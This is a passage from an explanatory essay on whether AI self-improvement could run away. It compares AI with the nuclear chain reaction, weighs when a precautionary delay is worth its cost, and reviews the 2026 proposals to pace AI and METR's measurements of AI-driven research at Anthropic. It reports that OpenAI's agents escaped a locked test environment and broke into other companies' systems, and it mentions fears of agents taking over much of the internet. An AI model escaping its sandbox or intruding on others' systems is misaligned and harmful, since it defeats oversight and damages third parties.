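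Surveys reach a larger and less selected group. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 AI researchers for forecasts. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. A forecast that moves this much in a year makes a weak prior, and knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting it. Still, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that people who manage risks often have nothing better than rough and contested expert judgement. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had no large statistical trials.

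The choice of prior can matter as much as the argument. In the earlier example, a person with a prior of 5% ends up at 39%, while someone who trusts the argument just as much but starts from 50% ends up at 66%.

People choose different priors largely because they disagree about what causes what. Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from AI and looked for the disagreements that produced the others. Of these, about 40% concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. For example, Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. The sample comes from one podcast, but it suggests that evidence about how AI develops could narrow these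 disagreements.

In 2011, Kruel asked why nobody had seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess from the rules alone. AlphaZero did it in 2017, which should have made him less sceptical about what machines can learn without human examples.

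## What does the history of the chain reaction show about predicting a runaway process?

The nuclear chain reaction is the best-known runaway process that a scientist described before anyone produced it. It went from speculation in 1933 to a working reactor in 1942. People on both sides of the argument about AI have drawn lessons from it.

### From "moonshine" to fission

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a talk in Leicester on a quarter-century of work on turning one element into another. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a summary of the talk in the journal *Nature*, includes a warning to people who hoped to get power this way that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". The summary does not name the speaker who gave this warning, but a news agency report in the Ashburton Guardian, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), attributes it to Rutherford.

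Rutherford's warning was right for the methods physicists had at the time. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the experiment used much more energy than it produced. If Rutherford meant the warning to cover every method, he overlooked a process in which one nuclear reaction sets off the next. The neutron, which would make this possible, had been discovered the year before and was expected, according to *Nature*'s summary, to become a very powerful tool for research.

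Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper. According to the American Physical Society, he first proposed a nuclear chain reaction that year. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could produce four, then eight, and so on. Szilard patented the idea but did not know which element would work, and he failed to find one in his experiments. In December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, that the patent no longer needed to be maintained.

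That same month, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split roughly in half, a process called nuclear fission. The physicist Enrico Fermi had split uranium in the same way in 1934 but thought he had made new, heavier elements. According to the Atomic Archive, nobody realised what he had done for another five years.

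Niels Bohr announced the discovery of nuclear fission at a conference in Washington on 26 January 1939. EBSCO's *Fermi Creates the First Controlled Nuclear Fission Chain Reaction* recounts that Fermi and Szilard saw at once that neutrons from one fission might cause another. This depended on how many neutrons each fission released, which nobody knew. Within about three months, teams in New York and Paris had measured the number at between two and four.

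Szilard's abstract idea of a chain reaction was correct from the start, but for more than five years he could not determine from it whether one was possible in practice. The answer depended on a property of uranium that physicists could measure within weeks once they knew what to look for.

### How k and delayed neutrons set the pace

The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of fissions that each fission causes. It is much lower than the number of neutrons released, because some neutrons escape and other atoms absorb many of the rest. A larger pile of uranium loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so k rises as the pile grows.

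Uranium atoms occasionally split on their own, so there are always a few neutrons about. If k is below 1, each of these natural fissions starts a chain that dies out. The average number of fissions in the whole chain is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

If each fission causes k more on average, the total number of fissions, counting the first, is 1 + k + k² + and so on. This sum is 10 if k is 0.9, 100 if k is 0.99 and 1,000 if k is 0.999. Once k is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the reaction grows until something stops it.

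How fast a chain reaction grows depends on the time between one fission and the next. More than 99% of the neutrons come out immediately, and in a pile of uranium and graphite these prompt neutrons cause the next fission after about a thousandth of a second. The other 0.65% are delayed neutrons, which come from the decaying fragments of split atoms after an average of about 13 seconds.

Suppose k is 1.0006. It takes about 1,155 generations for the reaction to double, because 1.0006 multiplied by itself 1,155 times is 2. If every neutron were prompt, this would take 1.2 seconds. But the few delayed neutrons are so slow that they raise the average generation time from 0.001 seconds to about 0.086 seconds, which makes the doubling time about 100 seconds. (A fuller calculation gives a little over a minute.)

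Delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while the chain cannot sustain itself without them. At a k of 1.0006, the prompt neutrons from each fission cause only 0.994 further fissions, too few to sustain the reaction alone. At a k of about 1.0065, called prompt criticality, they become sufficient. The margin between a controllable reactor and a runaway one is therefore about 0.65%.

| k | Delayed neutrons | What the reaction does |
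|---|---|---|
| 0.9994 | Yes | Levels off |
| 1.0006 | Yes | Doubles in about a minute |
| 1.0006 | None (imaginary case) | Doubles in 1.2 seconds |
| 1.01 | Yes | Doubles in about 0.2 seconds |

A pile whose reaction rate doubled five times a second would wreck itself before anyone could react, but it would not explode like an atomic bomb. In a bomb, each generation of fissions takes about a hundred-millionth of a second. If each fission caused two more (k = 2), eighty generations would split roughly a kilogram of uranium in less than a millionth of a second.

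### How Fermi found the critical point

In the autumn of 1942 Fermi's team built Chicago Pile-1 under the stands of a university stadium, stacking graphite blocks and lumps of uranium in layers. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), a wartime report, later declassified, describes how the team predicted the size at which k would reach 1.

Every night the team left indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The reading rose from 42 counts a minute at layer 15 to 12,400 at layer 54. Part of this rise came from the pile getting bigger. To allow for that, Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the reading, which gave a number that would fall to zero at the critical size. It was 390 at layer 15, 229 at layer 29, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54.

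A straight line through the last two of these points reaches zero just before layer 56, where Fermi put the critical size. A line through the first two reaches zero at about layer 49. The early measurements alone would have predicted the critical size seven layers too early, which is an error on the safe side. The prediction became accurate because the team kept measuring as they approached the threshold, and the last extrapolation covered only two layers.

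Theory and small-scale tests had not been accurate enough on their own. The team had planned a roughly spherical pile, but it reached the critical size before they finished the sphere. Fermi concluded that the earlier experiments had probably underestimated k by 0.003 or 0.004, which is about half the margin between a controllable reaction and a runaway one. The team had guarded against such errors with strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Any one strip was enough to keep the pile below the critical point, and the team removed the strips only once a day, to check progress.

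On 2 December Fermi had the last strip withdrawn in stages and predicted whether the reading would level off or keep climbing. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006 and the reaction rate doubled roughly every minute. The team stopped it at about half a watt. Ten days later they ran the pile at 200 watts, but went no higher because of the radiation outside the building.

In September 1944 the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, started normally and then shut itself down within hours. Xenon-135, a product of fission, was absorbing so many neutrons that k fell below 1. The effect had been far too weak to notice at the lower power of the Chicago reactor. Physicists had an excellent theory of the chain reaction by then, but they had left out a substance that mattered only at powers they had not yet tried.

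### What Yudkowsky took from the pile

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) used the pile to answer people who thought self-improving AI would improve slowly because AI research was slow. He said this confused the speed of research into a process with the speed of the process. Physicists took years to build the first pile, but that didn't determine how fast the neutrons inside it multiplied. Similarly, researchers might need decades to build an AI that could improve itself, and the AI might then improve within days.

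He also pointed out that the physicists had added material slowly and steadily. The pile's size changed little between a k of 0.9994 and a k of 1.0006, yet the reaction levels off at the first value and keeps growing at the second. Steady progress in AI might likewise lead to a sudden change once each improvement caused more than one further improvement.

The first of these points is logically correct. The long, slow history of AI research does not show that self-improvement would be slow, or that it would be fast, because the speed depends on the generation time. The pile ran away in minutes because it went through hundreds of generations per minute. At three months per generation, roughly the time it took to train a new model in 2025, a process with a k of 1.0006 would take almost 290 years to double.

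In a later debate Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. The pile partly fits this picture. Anyone judging it by its heat would have noticed nothing, since it gave off only half a watt even after it became critical. But the neutron readings had risen almost three-hundredfold before then, and Fermi could tell from them where the threshold was. If AI resembles the pile, economic growth may well be a poor warning sign, while direct measurements of AI's contribution to AI research could be a good one.

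### Grace's correction

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, pointed out that the history contains two sudden changes and that Yudkowsky's analogy concerns only one of them, the change in a single pile when it becomes critical. People who remember only the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons may therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

The other change was in the power of explosives. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 about five million times. This happened because engineers switched from chemical to nuclear energy. A chemical reaction releases a few electronvolts per molecule, while a fission releases about 200 million, and engineers had no intermediate energy source to use first. Conventional explosives also work by chain reactions, so the chain reaction doesn't explain why the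 new weapons were so much stronger.

Grace considered whether the need for a critical mass might explain the jump after all, by ruling out small, weak nuclear weapons. But physicists had known about fission for less than seven years when they exploded the first bomb. Even if nuclear weapons had grown steadily stronger over those years, explosives would still have made as much progress as in about a thousand years at the earlier rate.

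She thought the jump in explosive power had no obvious counterpart in AI. The best candidate may be speed, since transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. But computers have had that advantage for decades, and gaining it did not make AI leap past people. The history of the bomb therefore can't support a prediction of a similar jump in AI, which would need evidence about AI itself.

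### Does self-improvement have a k?

Yudkowsky acknowledged the main weakness of his analogy in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). Neutrons are identical, so the same event can repeat billions of times, but a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to invent something new each time. Yudkowsky thought we might still ask, in broad terms, how many further improvements each improvement triggers on average.

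In simple cases this works. *Recursion, Magic* (2008) puts the gains of a self-optimising compiler at 20%, then 4%, then 0.8%, and so on, so k is 0.2 and the total gain never exceeds 25%. It also describes EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. The program had rules of thumb for solving problems and rules for changing any of its rules, including the rules for changing rules. It won a championship in a war game, with some help from Lenat, but then ran out of useful changes, so its k, if it had one, was below 1.

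For AI research in general, counting improvements is much harder. Alexey Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, objects that neutrons are physical things that we can count, whereas intelligence is a measure of performance. Someone has to test an AI to find out whether it has improved, and small gains need long tests. In his example, a chess program that should be 1% better than its predecessor might win 5,050 out of 10,000 games against it and lose 4,950. If the two programs were equally good, the new one would still do at least that well about one time in six, so even 10,000 games are not really enough.

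The economic models' closest equivalent to k is r, the returns to research, which also has a threshold at 1. A chain reaction dies out below its threshold, but AI software with an r below 1 keeps improving, more and more slowly.

Crossing the threshold therefore matters much less at first. When β is 1 in the growth equation, ten doublings take 10.02 times as long as the first if r is 0.9994, and 9.98 times as long if r is 1.0006, a difference too small to detect. Yudkowsky's comparison between 0.9994 and 1.0006 does not carry over to these models because it depends on something peculiar to neutrons. A large change in r would still matter a great deal.

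There is also no constant behind r like the number of neutrons per fission, which is the same in New York and Paris and did not change when Fermi built a bigger pile. Estimates of r depend on how economists measure research effort, and r itself may change as AI improves. Fermi's k also shifted slightly with the air pressure, but he could correct for that by moving a strip of cadmium an inch or so.

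Delayed neutrons may offer a better comparison than the multiplication factor, k. A few delayed neutrons set the pace of a reactor, and the slow work of training sets the pace of an AI laboratory in much the same way, as long as the laboratory's quick improvements run out without a new model. If the quick improvements could sustain themselves, the pace could rise abruptly. Nobody has measured how close any laboratory is to that point.

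In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the pile was safe because Fermi understood it, and that nobody understands AI nearly as well. They are right, but this lack of understanding counts against confident predictions of an explosion as well as confident predictions of safety. A commenter on the 2008 post had already argued that Fermi could say something would happen between layers 56 and 57 because he had a precise model, and that Yudkowsky had no such model of AI.

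### What could someone in 1800 have concluded?

It may be possible to conclude something even without a precise model. In the 2021 discussion *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, Bensinger proposed a thought experiment about this. Suppose an alien tells someone in 1800 that an entirely new kind of physics will one day let people build bombs that can destroy cities. How likely should that person think it is that the first such bomb will do something far worse, such as destroy the Earth?

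Bensinger answered that they should not be confident either way, because how much damage the bomb does depends on physics they don't know. They can learn almost nothing about it from the history of ships and buildings, which mostly got bigger by small steps. He made the same objection to people who argued from the gradual history of other technologies that a sudden leap in AI was very unlikely.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the historical record should still inform the prediction. If about one technology in twenty had produced a sudden jump, the person in 1800 could start with a 5% probability and revise it as they learned more. Hearing the words "totally new physics" would be a good reason to raise it. But Shah saw no comparable reason for AI, because he did not think a human brain was a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network. Bensinger replied that he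 was comparing AI with human beings, whose intelligence had already transformed the world once.

Shah's method seems better, although it leaves a lot of room for disagreement about the starting figure. Someone in 1800 did have a clue that a source of energy much stronger than fire existed, because the Sun had obviously been shining for a very long time. Within fifty years, physicists could calculate that a Sun made of coal would burn out in a few thousand years. But they could not have worked out from this that uranium was the right material, that a chain reaction would release the energy, or how large the explosion would be.

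Like Szilard in 1933, Good in 1965 and Yudkowsky in 2008 could describe a mechanism and the condition under which it would run away, but they had no working example and no measurements. AI researchers in 2026 have both, so their position is more like that of physicists in early 1939. Unlike AI researchers, though, those physicists were about to measure a constant of nature.

AI researchers may also have to build first and understand later. One commenter on the 2021 discussion observed that physicists worked out the mathematics of the bomb before they built it, whereas Thomas Savery patented his steam engine in 1698 and Sadi Carnot did not publish the theory of such engines until 1824. The commenter exaggerated how well theory served the bomb's designers, since the Hiroshima bomb split less than 2% of its uranium. But deep learning, like the steam engine, has clearly come before its theory.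 Engineers improved steam engines for more than a century without being able to calculate how much better an engine could get.

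## How much caution does an uncertain theory of disaster justify?

Engineers could learn from a steam engine explosion and build a better engine, but the physicists who designed the atomic bomb had to consider an accident that nobody would survive. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nuclei in the surrounding air fuse. If this released enough heat to make the next layer fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who directed the bomb project's work on plutonium, thought it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. He reportedly would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million.

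### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Before the first test, in July 1945, the physicists satisfied themselves that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in an August 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602. They compared the energy that hot air would gain with the energy it would lose. A nuclear reaction can spread through the air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. If it stays above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

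Air is mostly nitrogen, and the three physicists most feared a reaction between two nitrogen nuclei. Nobody had measured how often such nuclei react, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic version, every pair of nuclei that touched would react, which gave each nucleus a target area of two barns, the unit physicists use for such areas. In experiments that fired neutrons at nitrogen, the target area had peaked at about an eighth of a barn. The three physicists also assumed that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts, a little under a tenth of the energy of a fission, and that all of it would stay where it was released.

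Most of the losses came from radiation. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes instead of keeping the fire hot.

The losses were larger than the gains at every temperature, but the safety factor shrank as the air got hotter. It fell to about 1.6 at just over 10 million electronvolts, which is more than 100 billion degrees. A bomb would also have to heat a lot of air to that temperature, because the particles from each reaction travel a long way before they stop. Heating a sphere of air 57 metres in radius would take all the energy in about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, compared with the 64 kilograms of uranium in the Hiroshima bomb. In such a large fireball, escaping radiation would also collide with hot electrons and carry off more of their energy.

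Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted a distant possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. They recommended further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

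Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk of igniting the air had been greater at the first test, when their conclusions depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Later work supported those conclusions. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore laboratory, calculated that no bomb could ignite the air or the oceans. Igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

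### Castle Bravo

A later calculation about fusion was badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

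The bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium. According to Brookings, lithium-6 made up 40% of the lithium, and nearly all the rest was lithium-7. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it produces tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, which fuses readily with deuterium. The designers expected lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing. But neutrons from the explosion also turned lithium-7 into tritium and helium, according to The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People*. The extra tritium made the explosion about two and a half times as powerful as predicted.

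The physicists of 1946 were looking for an upper limit, while Bravo's designers in 1954 wanted the most likely yield. An upper limit can hold despite many mistakes of detail if every doubtful number is chosen to overstate the danger. But it covers only the processes that somebody has thought of, and Bravo's designers had misjudged a material they chose themselves. If Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had overlooked something that multiplied the energy gains by two and a half, the error would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6. They had more protection than that number suggests, because they had exaggerated the reaction rate and no bomb could heat enough air to the temperature at which that factor applied. We can't infer from two calculations how often physicists make such mistakes, but Bravo does show why argument risk matters.

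### What is a delay worth?

After Bravo, the designers corrected their theory and went on testing, but if LA-602 had been wrong and the atmosphere had burned, nobody could have corrected it. This difference is the main argument for caution. It may be right to guard against a mistake we can't recover from, even if we think it unlikely.

A common way to decide how much to spend on such protection is to compare expected losses. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A delay is worthwhile if:

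(p − q) × L > C

Here p is the chance of disaster without the delay, q is the chance with it, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is the cost of the delay.

Suppose a new technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, and a year of safety research would halve that chance. Delaying the technology for that research would prevent an expected four million deaths (0.0005 × 8 billion). The delay is worth it if the technology would save a million lives a year by curing diseases, but does more harm than good if it would save ten million.

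| Chance of disaster without the delay | Expected deaths prevented by halving it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 million |
| 1 in 10 | 400 million |

About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10, the delay would be worthwhile even if the technology could prevent all of those deaths. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the delay would be worthwhile only if it led to fewer than 40,000 deaths.

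The answer depends just as much on what people do during the delay. If the year of research reduced the risk by a hundredth instead of a half, the number of deaths prevented in the example would fall from four million to 80,000. If nobody learned anything, the delay would only postpone the disaster.

Compton's limit was stricter than it needed to be if we count only the people then alive. The world had about 2.3 billion people, so three chances in a million meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, fewer than the war killed on an average day. The limit is easier to defend if we also count the people who would never be born. But nobody knows how many there would be, and L can become so large that almost any p seems to justify almost any precaution.

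### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

In 2007 Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness justifies believing in God. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill 10³⁰ people in another universe if you refuse. You put the chance that the threat is real at 1 in 10²⁰. The expected loss from refusing is then ten billion lives, so by expected value you should hand over the wallet. If you assign a lower probability, the stranger can offset it by threatening more people.

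One reply is that you could just as easily imagine a stranger who will kill those people if you do pay. With no evidence for either story, you have no reason to act on one rather than the other. The fear of igniting the atmosphere was different, because it came from a known kind of reaction and physicists could calculate whether it would spread. Philosophers still disagree about how to treat tiny probabilities in general.

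People who worry about AI mostly avoid the problem of Pascal's mugging by giving much higher probabilities of disaster, such as Carlsmith's figure of more than 10%. That is far too high to dismiss as a mugging, but it still needs good reasons to support it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that nobody can estimate the probability of AI causing human extinction well enough for governments to rely on the result. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but there is no such record for human extinction, and no tested theory from which to calculate the chance that AI will cause it. On their view, the published probabilities are guesses that look like measurements. They prefer policies that do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

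This is a strong objection to basing a law on the difference between 5% and 10%. It is a weaker reason to do nothing, because carrying on is also a policy that depends on a guess about the risk. We can also calculate how high the risk must be to justify a precaution. If a year's delay leads to a million deaths but halves the risk, it is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 1 in 4,000. Someone who is unsure whether the risk is 1% or 20% doesn't need to decide, because both are above that threshold. But they do need a reason to think the delay would halve the risk, and nobody has tested that either.

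The people harmed by caution are easy to overlook because no one can identify them afterwards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. Delaying medical research leads to more deaths like his, which are irreversible. It therefore matters a great deal what people delay. The calculation in LA-602 took a little of three physicists' time, while stopping the bomb project would have been a far greater sacrifice. A doubtful theory of disaster can easily justify such a calculation without justifying a halt.

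### How fear of disaster can start a race

The bomb project itself began as a precaution. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with Szilard's help, warning President Roosevelt that a chain reaction might lead to extremely powerful bombs. Einstein also pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered fission. But by 1942 German officials had decided that they could not build a bomb in time to affect the war, and in late 1944 Allied investigators found evidence that Germany did not have one. Joseph Rotblat left the American project after learning this, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own bomb project.

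The possibility that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere was a reason to stop, while the possibility that Germany would build one first was a reason to hurry. To choose between stopping and hurrying, Compton had to decide which disaster was worse and how likely each one was.

AI companies face a similar conflict. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow down because people might lose control of AI. He also calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

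Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, two laboratories would both rather slow down together than race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. Fear can make this worse, because the more dangerous a laboratory believes AI to be, the more it may want to finish ahead of a rival it considers careless. An agreement to slow down together would remove that reason to hurry if each laboratory could check that the other was keeping to it.

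### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case this ever became necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

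You can support the open letter from frontier lab employees without believing that an intelligence explosion is likely. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that nobody knows what will happen, but that in many possible futures people will need to be able to slow AI down. If they wait until then to prepare, thezvi adds, it will be too late to coordinate well. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similarly conditional terms, saying only that AI progress "may be so high" at some point that the world will need to slow it. Preparing to slow AI down is a much smaller step than actually slowing it, so a fairly small chance of needing the tools is enough to justify preparing.

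In September Amodei argued for slowing down immediately. Calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense to him because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could learn little about such dangers by studying them. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from the models of 2026, and that an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. His argument concerns the gap between p and q in the formula for expected loss.

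One of his two reasons was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its agents escaped from a locked test environment and broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident did little damage, but Amodei extrapolated from it and feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

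In November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. It would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could get longer. It applies only to research on making AI more capable, so people could still use the new model to look for medicines, which limits the harm from the delay.

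On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which treats human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it surpasses people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold of ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman have not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

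AI companies that could slow down by themselves are asking for a law because they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which a careful company can fall behind unless its competitors follow the same rules. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped, and that this put it at a real disadvantage.

### What opponents say

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would protect big companies from competition. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while businesses that make many small, customised models cannot. A law that covered only the most capable models would avoid much of this problem. But VandeHei and Allen point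 out that safety advocates also worry about small models, because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

Sacks would rather hold companies liable for the harm their products cause, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability has the advantage that courts can measure harm after it happens, so no official has to guess a probability beforehand. It suits accidents like the one in July but works badly for the disasters Amodei fears most, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and there might be nobody left to sue it.

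Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change its course, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei's company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for it to slow down. That is a good reason to have somebody else set the rules and check that they are followed, though it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

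Other critics think the proposals do far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI will escape human control after six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would delay the escape by 84 days. He believes a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. If the disaster is as likely as Häggström thinks, 84 days is too short a delay. But if one company stops and the others carry on, the risk may fall much less than he hopes, and Amodei thinks it could even rise.

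Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor, like the cadmium strips in Chicago Pile-1. This overstates what his plan can do, because a waiting period only lengthens each generation, while a control rod can stop the reaction. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect with a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are two to three times as long as a single wait, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

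## What do measurements of AI doing AI research show?

Amodei called for a slowdown partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. The most thorough outside check of that claim is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff studied Anthropic's research from August to October that year.

### How METR measured progress at Anthropic

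Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on its study of Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not try those models itself and worked only from records and interviews.

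METR compared models using AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many tests into one number. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall conclusion is less precise than that interval. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Other ways of analysing the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make the 1.4 misleading.

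The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos models with no other change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also matched the points quite well.

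METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. That would make the speed-up due to AI about 1.7-fold. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure in its forecasts. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic told METR that they saw "signs of life".

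*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This would be important evidence against economic models in which a shortage of chips for experiments soon halts progress, but it is one of the findings outsiders are least able to check. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Anthropic explained that these details could help other developers move faster.

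Readers therefore have an uncertain public measurement, AECI, and private evidence that they cannot check. METR's judgement deserves some weight because its staff saw that evidence and nobody paid them for a particular answer. The 80% figure is still a guess, even for people who saw all the evidence.

A dispute over an earlier report suggests how much can depend on the private figures. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already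 have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How much faster are the researchers?

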